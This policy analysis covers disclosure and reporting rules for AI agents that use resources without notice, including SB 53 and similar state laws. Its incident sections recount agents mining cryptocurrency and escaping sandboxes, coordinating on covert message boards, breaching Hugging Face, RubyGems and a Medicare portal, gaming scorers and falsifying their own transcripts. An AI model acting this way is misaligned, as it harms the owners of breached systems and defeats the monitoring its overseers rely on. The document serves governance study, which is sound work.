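# Disclosure rules for AI agents that use computing resources without notice

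## Background: what an unannounced action is and what a duty to disclose consists of

A disclosure rule for AI agents is a legal requirement or a company's own commitment to report what an agent did with computing power, accounts or money that nobody asked it to use. Such rules are recent and patchy, but the idea is old. Airlines must report certain collisions and makers of medical devices must report malfunctions, as Wei and Heim (2025) describe in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. These duties fall on the company because it usually knows of the event before anyone else does. Governments now have a reason to consider similar rules for agents. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two leading AI companies each published accounts of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems during tests, as Schwab, Naidoo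 and colleagues note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

### Agents, compute and who pays

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running code or using online accounts, with little human direction. A chatbot that only returns text is not an agent in this sense, but the same model becomes part of one when software lets it open files, send commands and read the results. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five features: an agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, uses outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes something outside itself (by sending an email or completing a payment, for example) and adjusts its plan to the results. The paper also notes that the EU AI Act does not define "agent", so the word has no settled legal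 boundary there. How much independence a system needs to count as an agent is partly a matter of convention. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents on the market, includes systems that do most of a task alone but still depend on the user for critical decisions.

The developer, called the "provider" in the EU AI Act, is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the company or person that puts an agent to work. They are often different companies, but developers also use agents internally, including agents that run on unreleased models. Much of the concern about internal use is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which laws mostly define by the amount of computing used to train them. Here, "operator" means whoever the agent is working for, which is usually the deployer but is the developer when the use is internal.

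Compute is computing power, usually measured in hours of processor use, and whoever owns or rents the machines pays for it. AI work mostly uses graphics processing units (GPUs). Some developers train models on their own machines and others rent from specialised companies, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. A renter pays a cloud provider, a company that supplies computing over the internet, for the time the machines run, so unrequested use appears on the bill. A company that owns its machines gets no such bill, but unrequested use still displaces other work the processors could have done.

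An agent gains control of computing resources when someone connects it to them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for everything an agent can reach: its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. For a coding agent, Nannini and colleagues include the code repository, the terminal and the company's cloud infrastructure. The model produces a command as text, the surrounding software executes it, and the output goes back to the model, which produces the next command. A command that starts sixteen rented processors passes through the same loop as one that lists the files in a folder. The cloud provider checks that the credential (a password or digital key) is valid, but it cannot check whether anyone wanted the job.

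Agents can also reach machines that nobody meant to connect, for instance with a key that someone left in a shared file, and this can happen without an attacker. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public records of agent-related events and found 92 failures that no adversary had triggered. They describe agent failures as failures of a whole system, in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tool access, untrusted content and delegated authority.

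### Three faults that are easy to confuse

Covert resource use is an agent's use of compute, storage, accounts or money that its operator did not ask for and was not told about. The term does not imply intent. It covers both an agent that starts a needless job because its instructions were vague and one that disguises the job. Words like "rogue" suggest intent, and they do not distinguish between three complaints: that nobody authorised the action, that nobody was told about it, and that nobody can explain why it happened.

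An agent can have access to a computing resource without clear permission for every use of it. A deployer may give an agent the key to a cloud account for one purpose, but the key will work for any other. Whether a job outside that purpose is unauthorised depends on whether the deployer permitted general use of the account or only use for the original task. Few people write down which they mean when they set an agent up.

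Whether an agent gives notice is separate from whether it has permission. An agent can act within its permissions without telling the operator, or exceed them and say so plainly in its final summary. Some cases are harder to classify, such as when the only trace is one line in a million-line log that no person reads. If a disclosure rule counted that line as notice, most hidden use would comply with the rule. Otherwise, the rule has to specify who must see what information.

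According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, even developers often find it hard to predict how and why general-purpose models come to behave in certain ways. A company may therefore know exactly which job ran, on which machines and at what cost, but be unable to explain why it ran.

These problems have different remedies. Narrower permissions can prevent unauthorised use, and research into the inner workings of models may one day explain their actions. A reporting duty mainly addresses the lack of notice. It can also reveal the other two problems, but requiring a full explanation before a company could file would give the company a reason to delay reporting.

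### The parts of a reporting duty

Schwab and colleagues divide a reporting duty into four elements: a body to report to, a trigger, a time limit and a consequence for not reporting. They argue that nobody can enforce the duty in practice if any element is missing. In the twenty jurisdictions they mapped, they found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of AI incident reporting, but only three state both a time limit and a consequence. A full description of the duty must also cover who must report, what the report contains and what protection it receives.

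Deciding who must report is harder for agents than for aircraft. The developer knows the model, the deployer knows the task, and the owner of the machines sees the load on them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that the signs of an incident can be scattered across partner companies, cloud providers and the firms that build on a model, so that no single party sees them all. A duty on one party covers only what that party can see. Other channels can fill part of the gap. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes combining mandatory reports by organisations with voluntary reports and with "citizen" reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups.

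When a reporting deadline starts to run matters more than how many days it allows. Hidden use may go unnoticed for weeks, so a deadline counted from the event could pass before anybody knows there is something to report. Counting from discovery avoids this but rewards a company for not looking. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes scaling the limit to severity, from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest that the company send a short notice soon after discovery and later amend it with the results of its investigation.

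The official templates and proposals that Sidhu and colleagues compared largely agree on what a report should contain. All cover the timeline, the system involved, the cause and the impact, but they differ most on cause. The European Commission asks at first only for a likely cause and leaves the root cause to the final report, while CSET and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ask for detailed categories from the outset. The Commission's approach looks more workable when nobody can yet explain an agent's behaviour. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for a voluntary American reporting hub, recommends forms that require as little information as possible but have room for as much as companies are willing to give, so that fear of leaking secrets would not keep them from reporting.

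Protection covers what the recipient may do with a report and who may learn the reporter's name. The usual model is American aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports for the regulator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites this arrangement as a way to encourage reporting. Pilots know that NASA cannot punish an airline. Croxton and colleagues used the same reasoning to choose the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets standards but does not enforce them, as the recipient for their hub.

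A duty to disclose with no penalty is close to a request, but the prospect of a fine can discourage people from volunteering what they know. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely succeed both in helping people learn and in holding companies to account, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs.

### Harm or behaviour as the trigger

Most of the disagreement about AI reporting is about the trigger, the event that makes a report compulsory. A harm-based trigger requires that injury, damage or another stated loss has happened. The OECD's definition of an AI incident is harm-based and lists injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A behaviour-based trigger depends on what the system did, whether or not harm followed. An example would be a duty to report every time an agent used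 a credential that nobody had given it.

Harm is comparatively easy to establish, and requiring disclosure only when harm occurs keeps the number of reports down. But the duty then begins only after the damage is done. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, which places it between harm and mere misbehaviour. In other fields, near misses make up much of the record. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 per cent caused none. Kumar and colleagues found 336 records in which a generative AI system itself had acted, of which 81 involved real harm to someone. That share doesn't measure how often agents fail, because it reflects what people chose to publish, including many researchers' demonstrations. A strict harm test would still leave out the other 255 records.

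Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, make a careful case for acting before harm occurs. They tested a set of criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response, using ten incidents, some with invented variations. One recurring problem was that a developer may see the dangerous event but not the damage, which happens outside its systems. They would accept a trigger without confirmed harm if three conditions all hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the risk and its result. They cite as precedent the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

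That argument doesn't apply well to covert use of compute. A single unannounced job worth a few thousand dollars does not by itself make irreversible harm likely, and it may not even be a near miss. Requiring agents to report such jobs therefore needs another justification. One possible reason is that small breaches give warning of large ones, a factual claim that can be tested. Another is that people are entitled to know who has been using their machines, whether or not that use predicts later harm.

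Behaviour-based triggers are also hard to draft. Deployers buy agents so that they need not approve every step, and a coding agent that starts a small test server has technically done something nobody requested. A workable rule has to separate ordinary initiative from excess, perhaps by the job's cost, whose machines the agent used, or whether it concealed the job. The rule also has to rest on facts that somebody records. Gomez and colleagues make the general point that a threshold is useless if it depends on data that no party holds.

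### Who could be told

A disclosure can go to four kinds of recipient, and each can respond differently. The operator can stop the agent and reduce its permissions. The owner of the affected machines can close off the access, look for other damage and ask for reimbursement. A regulator can compare reports from many companies and notice that the same model has done the same thing elsewhere. The public, including customers, researchers and journalists, can judge whether a company deserves its trust.

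The same report will not suit all four recipients. An owner needs to know which key the agent used, but publishing that detail before anyone has cancelled the key would encourage others to try it. A regulator may have little use for that detail but find the model's name very useful.

### Three invented cases

Later sections use the three invented cases below to compare the rules. In each case, an agent runs a job that nobody requested on 16 processors for 50 hours. Those 800 processor-hours cost $2,400 at $3 an hour. That price is realistic for an older chip, Nvidia's H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put actual rentals at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026 and the median advertised price at $3.53. The same hours would cost $7,616 on the newer B200, at the late-November price of $9.52 an hour given in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental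 Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). In all three cases, the job ends by itself, no data leaks, no machine fails, and nobody is injured.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A deployer | A deployer | The developer |
| Machines | Rented through the deployer's cloud account | Another company's | The developer's own cluster |
| Who bears the $2,400 | The deployer | The other company | The developer, in lost machine time |

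In case A, a company lets a deployed agent use its cloud account, and the agent runs the job there. The key is valid and the cloud provider gets paid, but the operator has lost $2,400 without knowing it. It is debatable whether the agent lacked authorisation, because it had permission to use the account but nobody gave it this task.

In case B, the deployed agent runs the job on another company's machines, using a working key that it came across during its task. Neither the owner of the machines nor the deployer gave permission. The owner pays for the job, though it may never have heard of the agent, and the deployer's own bill shows nothing unusual. If the deployer finds out, it has information the owner needs and an obvious motive to keep quiet.

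In case C, the agent runs the job on its developer's own cluster, either during training, when a model practises tasks by acting on computers, or while doing internal work for the company's staff. Frontier companies acknowledge that they have tens of thousands of agents running internally at any given time, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), so one more job is easy to overlook. The developer, the operator and the owner of the machines are the same company here, so a duty to inform the operator or the owner would not require telling anyone outside it.

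## Recorded cases of agents acting without notice, and how they came to light

Nearly all of the best-documented cases happened while AI companies were training or testing their own models. A firewall caught one case, and a developer found another while reviewing old records. Two became public because outside researchers found traces that agents had left on open websites.

### Cryptocurrency mining during training

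The clearest case of covert compute use involves ROME, a model for agents. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the model. The team was training ROME by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. ROME practised by running code inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting other machines.

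Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to probe the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured network or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

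The agent had diverted GPUs reserved for training to mining and opened a remote-access channel to an outside address. No one had prompted it to do either, and its tasks did not require them. According to the team, the mining took compute away from training and raised costs. The paper gives no amount, date or duration, so the loss could be smaller or much larger than the $2,400 in the three invented cases.

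ROME most resembles case C, since the developer ran the agent and bore the cost itself. The firewall detected outgoing traffic, not processor use, so a needless job that never contacted an outside address might have run unnoticed. The mining became public because the team chose to describe it in a technical paper, as its reason for adding safety examples to the training data. The team calls the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning, which does not explain why the agent took up mining in particular. The account rests on the team's own logs.

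### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked other agents for a missing file by leaving a note on an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart and offline. Over the following weeks the agents turned the server into a message board and found a way to reach the internet through it. By 4 July their traffic had put the server out of service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, but those leading the response did not know the board existed. Agents had built a new one by 8 July.

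The agents on the new board were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. Some of them looked for help on other companies' systems. One took over an application run by a customer of the cloud platform Modal and used it as a base for later attacks. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet, and by the next day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and its staff connected it to Hugging Face a day later. On 21 July OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public that its models were responsible.

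The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, with access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Only one or two agents had previously been thought to be involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The public learned on 21 July who was responsible but did not learn the scale until 26 August.

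Many of the agents had received impossible tasks. They wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, and they hoped to find clues on Hugging Face. Many recognised that the attack was out of bounds but joined anyway because they expected the results to help the group. The group also had some organisation. In its active periods, one agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board.

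The finding about records may matter most for a reporting rule. At least 20 per cent of the agents the investigators studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained successful falsification, all of it small in scale. Where the agents explained themselves, they wanted to mislead the scorer, not people. But a false log also misleads people who read it, and a company that compiles its report from such logs could unknowingly pass on the error.

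The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's response and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that, apart from the removals they marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The agents used a good deal of computing power without permission, though it was not their goal. OpenAI notes that the message board let them pool computing power from separate test runs. The takeover on Modal resembles case B because the application belonged to a customer who had no part in the test. In its post, OpenAI says it notified Hugging Face and the maker of the package software, but it does not mention notifying that customer.

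The date when OpenAI discovered the problem is hard to establish. One internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx et al., 2026) includes a timeline in which a security alert on 27 June led responders to a test run that they decided not to stop. The server failed a week later, but the investigation that uncovered the agents' activity began only after an alert on 19 July. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery could start on any of these dates, which span at least seven weeks. ROME raises the same difficulty because its developers had the firewall alerts well before they knew that an agent had caused them.

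OpenAI has done more than most to establish a cause. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. This fits METR's account that the agents were stuck and looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI also says its training contributed, because an earlier run had rewarded similar cheating.

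OpenAI is less convincing on whether it could have caught the attack sooner. The monitors that read its models' written reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved that monitoring after the incident, specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour involved, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar behaviour.

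### Traces on public websites

On 4 September 2026, Von Arx and colleagues, some of whom worked for the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety foundation, reported finding about 18,000 posts by agents. Most were on a German-language programming wiki that had received only 20 other edits in a decade. The agents were doing timed research tasks, though the researchers could not tell whether this was training or testing. The agents were supposed to read the web but not write to it, but they found a way to post and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

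The first successful post on the wiki dates from 24 May. In June a moderator began deleting the pages in alphabetical order, and one agent responded by creating a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* dates the discovery to late August and says nobody had noticed before then. The moderator had clearly noticed the posts, but may have had no way of knowing they were more than ordinary spam.

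OpenAI seems to have known about the posts well before the researchers published their account. Internet addresses linked to the company first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the posts all but stopped the next day. Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI found the board and stepped in. The timing is only circumstantial evidence, but Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board* cites sources who told Reuters that the company had known for weeks without making it public. The researchers' account appeared 75 days after the first visit. OpenAI's own report on Hugging Face came out between those dates and did not explicitly mention the wiki. The posts make it plain enough that the agents were trying to do better on their tasks. Their private reasoning would explain more, but only OpenAI has it.

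A week later, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) linked the company to an earlier unexplained incident. RubyGems is a public repository where programmers who use the Ruby language share packages of code. On 11 and 12 May, agents submitted more than 2,000 packages to it. The RubyGems team noticed at once, treated the submissions as a major attack and closed the site to new users for four days. Security companies examined the packages and named the campaign, but they could not explain why the packages were collecting documents that British local councils had already made public.

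The packages also made a documentation site, RubyDoc.info, run the agents' code on its machines. Like the takeover on Modal, this is close to case B, because an outside organisation supplied compute for somebody else's task. The agents also tried to steal users' access keys, and Kitts and colleagues do not know whether the agents succeeded. They also could not establish why the agents chose this approach, because they had only the packages to examine.

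Their attribution to OpenAI is an inference, though a good one. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, but this is weak evidence by itself because anyone can choose a name. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, gives more weight to the similarity between these tasks and those on the wiki, because OpenAI had by then confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. According to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems about the attack. Willison sees two possible explanations: either the company still could not find the attack in its logs after the Hugging Face incident, or it had found it and kept quiet. A reporting duty directly addresses the second case but does much less about the first, unless it also requires the company to look for such events.

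Both discoveries depended on the public records that the wiki and RubyGems keep, and on the fact that many of the agents came close to identifying themselves. About half of those on the wiki chose names that suggested a link to OpenAI, according to the Reuters report that Euronext carried. An agent with a neutral name on a private company's server would leave outsiders nothing to find. Within a week of the wiki report, volunteer researchers had found further sites on the open web, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

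### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI itself discovered that its agent had breached an Australian government website, nearly two months after the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*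 (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of what the company described as billions of past training and test runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Australians learned of the breach on 24 September, when SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) and other news reports covered the prime minister's announcement.

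The announcement came 97 days after the breach. OpenAI did not record the breach for the first 54 days. It then held the information for at least 29 days before sending its email, and another 14 days passed before the announcement. A strict deadline counted from discovery would have shortened only the 29 days. Better monitoring might have shortened the 54, and a proper channel for such reports would have helped on the Australian side. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) counts 84 days between breach and email, one more than by the Australian dates, because it uses the American date for the breach.

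According to the same blog, OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Wei and Heim's proposal of a short early notice, with details to follow, would avoid this delay. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), places the events in "internal training and evaluation". The research task explains what the agent was looking for, but not why it broke in to get it.

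### Google's Gemini and other tests

In May 2026 the security firm Irregular was testing the hacking skills of Google's Gemini model when the model got into the websites of three real companies. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributes this to a mistake in how Irregular configured the exercise. The Wall Street Journal made the incidents public about four months later (TechSpot, *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*, 2026). Until then Google had been one of the few AI labs without a disclosed security lapse, according to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

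Google stayed silent because, in its view, the model had acted appropriately and there was no misalignment (behaviour at odds with what its developers intend) to disclose. It told reporters that the model had guessed passwords for sites it believed were part of the test, and had stopped each time. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays an article in The Verge, adds that Google called this "mistaken identity". Google may well be right about the model, but the owner of a website has an interest in knowing that someone has guessed a password, whatever the guesser believed. A rule that applied only to misalignment would let developers decide for themselves whether they had anything to disclose.

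Other tests have produced similar events. According to METR, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. The Decoder reports that METR's own *Frontier Risk Report* documents dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute published its own account in July 2026, so disclosure in that case did not depend on the developer.

### An anecdote from ordinary use

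The evidence from commercial deployment, where most people will meet agents, is a single anecdote. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), Australia's cyber-security agency, repeats an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a customer used to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. ASD regards the episode as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way its user did not want.

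This case involved no transfer of compute, but the effect on the other customer is much like the effect on the owner in case B. The customer lost something to an agent working for someone else and may have had no way to tell that an agent was responsible.

None of the cases here matches case A, in which an agent quietly runs up its deployer's cloud bill. This does not show that such cases are rare, because the deployer loses only its own money and can settle the matter with its cloud provider or absorb the cost without telling anyone else.

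### Delays compared

The table below compares the six cases from training and testing that are documented in enough detail. They are not a representative sample of what agents do. Four of the six involve OpenAI, which may reflect how hard people searched for its agents after July 2026 and how readily those agents identified themselves. The delays shown are probably shorter than usual, because cases that are still hidden cannot appear in the table. ROME's is the only case in which compute was what the agent took. In the others, compute was at most a means to something else, so they are better evidence of how news of an agent's conduct spreads than of how often agents take compute without permission.

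In several cases the affected party saw the damage quickly but took much longer to learn who had caused it. The last two columns therefore show the number of days until the source was known.

| Case | Stage | Who noticed first | Until the affected party knew the source | Until the public knew the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Training | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Unknown (the developer was itself the affected party) | Unknown (paper dated December 2025) |
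| Hugging Face | Testing | Hugging Face, which announced the breach after 5 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| German wiki | Training or testing | The wiki's moderator | Unclear | 103 days |
| RubyGems | Unclear | The RubyGems team, within about a day | About 4 months | 123 days |
| Medicare portal | Training or testing | OpenAI, in a later review | 83 days | 97 days |
| Gemini | Testing | Unclear | Unclear | About 4 months |

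## The view that only grave incidents should be reported: California, New York and Illinois

California has required frontier developers to report certain AI incidents since January 2026. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, that no agent breakout so far has clearly been grave enough to trigger this duty. New York and Illinois have adopted essentially the same definition of a reportable event, and their laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The threshold is deliberately high, so that governments hear about the few events that could kill people or cause enormous losses without companies having to report everything else.

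### The case for a high threshold

The California Legislature wrote at the start of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, that it wanted to alert officials and the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It reasoned that prompt reports would let the state respond if a dangerous ability appeared in a model. The Center for AI Safety, in *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, likewise sees the reports as a way for governments to step in before an incident grows into a catastrophe. The Illinois sponsor, in a statement in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, weighs the hope of curing diseases against a responsibility to confront catastrophic risks.

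Another reason to start narrow is that nobody yet knows which rules for frontier AI will work. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in policies that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. They regard the law as a first step that collects evidence for later rules. The Reason Foundation defends the law similarly in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, arguing that because the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, the law should first produce the information that lawmakers need to refine it.

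A high threshold also limits how many reports officials have to read. This may be the best argument for it, though SB 53's findings do not mention it. California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Suppose a frontier company runs 30,000 agents internally, and each day one in a thousand does something nobody requested. If the rule covered all such conduct, that company alone would file 30 reports a day, or nearly 11,000 a year, and a report of an attack on a water supply could go unread among reports of test servers nobody requested.

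Politics also shaped the threshold. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, who then wrote SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the new bill "very light-touch" and said that, to meet opponents' concerns, lawmakers had dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology and business groups opposed it or wanted further amendments. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, blames industry lobbying for weakening it. That may be right, but a threshold that came out of lobbying could still be sensible.

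### Who must report in California

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", with extra duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Deployers, cloud providers and the owners of affected machines do not have to report anything. Any member of the public may file a report, but the Office of Emergency Services has to review only those from developers.

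The law requires companies to report only incidents that involve a frontier model. For incidents that involve models below the compute limit, it only encourages reporting, even by companies that have also trained larger models. Only a handful of models exceed the limit today, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

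More efficient training could keep those numbers lower. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of the most capable agents in use may therefore fall outside the reporting duty. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition, but the Legislature decides.

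### What counts as a critical safety incident

The law's name for a reportable event is "critical safety incident", a term that bills in Congress reuse. Its meaning depends on another term, "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

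- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of shares does not count. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere, risks from lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to.

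Not every report requires harm on that scale, though short summaries of the law can give that impression. Any one of four events is enough, and the harm required differs between them.

| Event | Harm required | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: unauthorised access to, change to or removal of a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its outputs) | Death or bodily injury | None |
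| Catastrophe: a catastrophic risk materialises | Harm resulting from it | The conduct must be of a kind listed above |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | None |
| Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None | It happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

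Injury to one person is enough to make an incident reportable under the weights and loss-of-control clauses. The catastrophe clause is most naturally read as requiring mass harm, because it refers to a risk of mass harm. A lawyer could argue that the word "harm" alone sets no minimum, but then the figures of 50 people and $1 billion would have almost no purpose.

The harm requirements for model weights and loss of control were probably added in the late amendments that the Assembly committee listed. The law's whistleblower chapter still counts property loss after a breach of model weights, but the reporting definition does not. Someone could therefore steal a frontier model without creating a duty to report under the weights clause if nobody was hurt.

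Only the deception clause is based on a model's behaviour, and it applies only if the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law gives no method for measuring the increase and no baseline, and the developer is the first to judge whether its own model meets this condition.

### Deadlines, contents and secrecy

Under the statute, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, although the Assembly committee's summary counts the 15 days from the incident itself. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This shorter deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it does not widen the duty to report. The law does not define discovery, so the starting date could be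 disputed in a case like the Hugging Face attack.

The reporting form has four items: the date, why the event meets the legal definition of a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. The developer does not have to explain the cause and may amend the report later. A company that is unsure whether an event meets the definition may prefer to file nothing rather than put in writing that its model caused a critical safety incident.

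Large frontier developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage such risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The summaries could include hidden use of compute on a developer's own cluster, but only if the company considers it relevant to catastrophic risk. The law does not require a list of incidents with the summaries.

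The public will not see individual reports, because California exempts them from its public records law. The Office and the state's Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the Office must also give the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

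A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty if they fail to.

### New York and Illinois

New York lawmakers had written their own law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, before California's text replaced much of it. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, then agreed on a mixture with the bill's sponsor, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, as Greenberg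 Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) records.

The final texts of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's four events almost word for word and use the same compute test and the same figures for catastrophic risk. The main differences are in procedure.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
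|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
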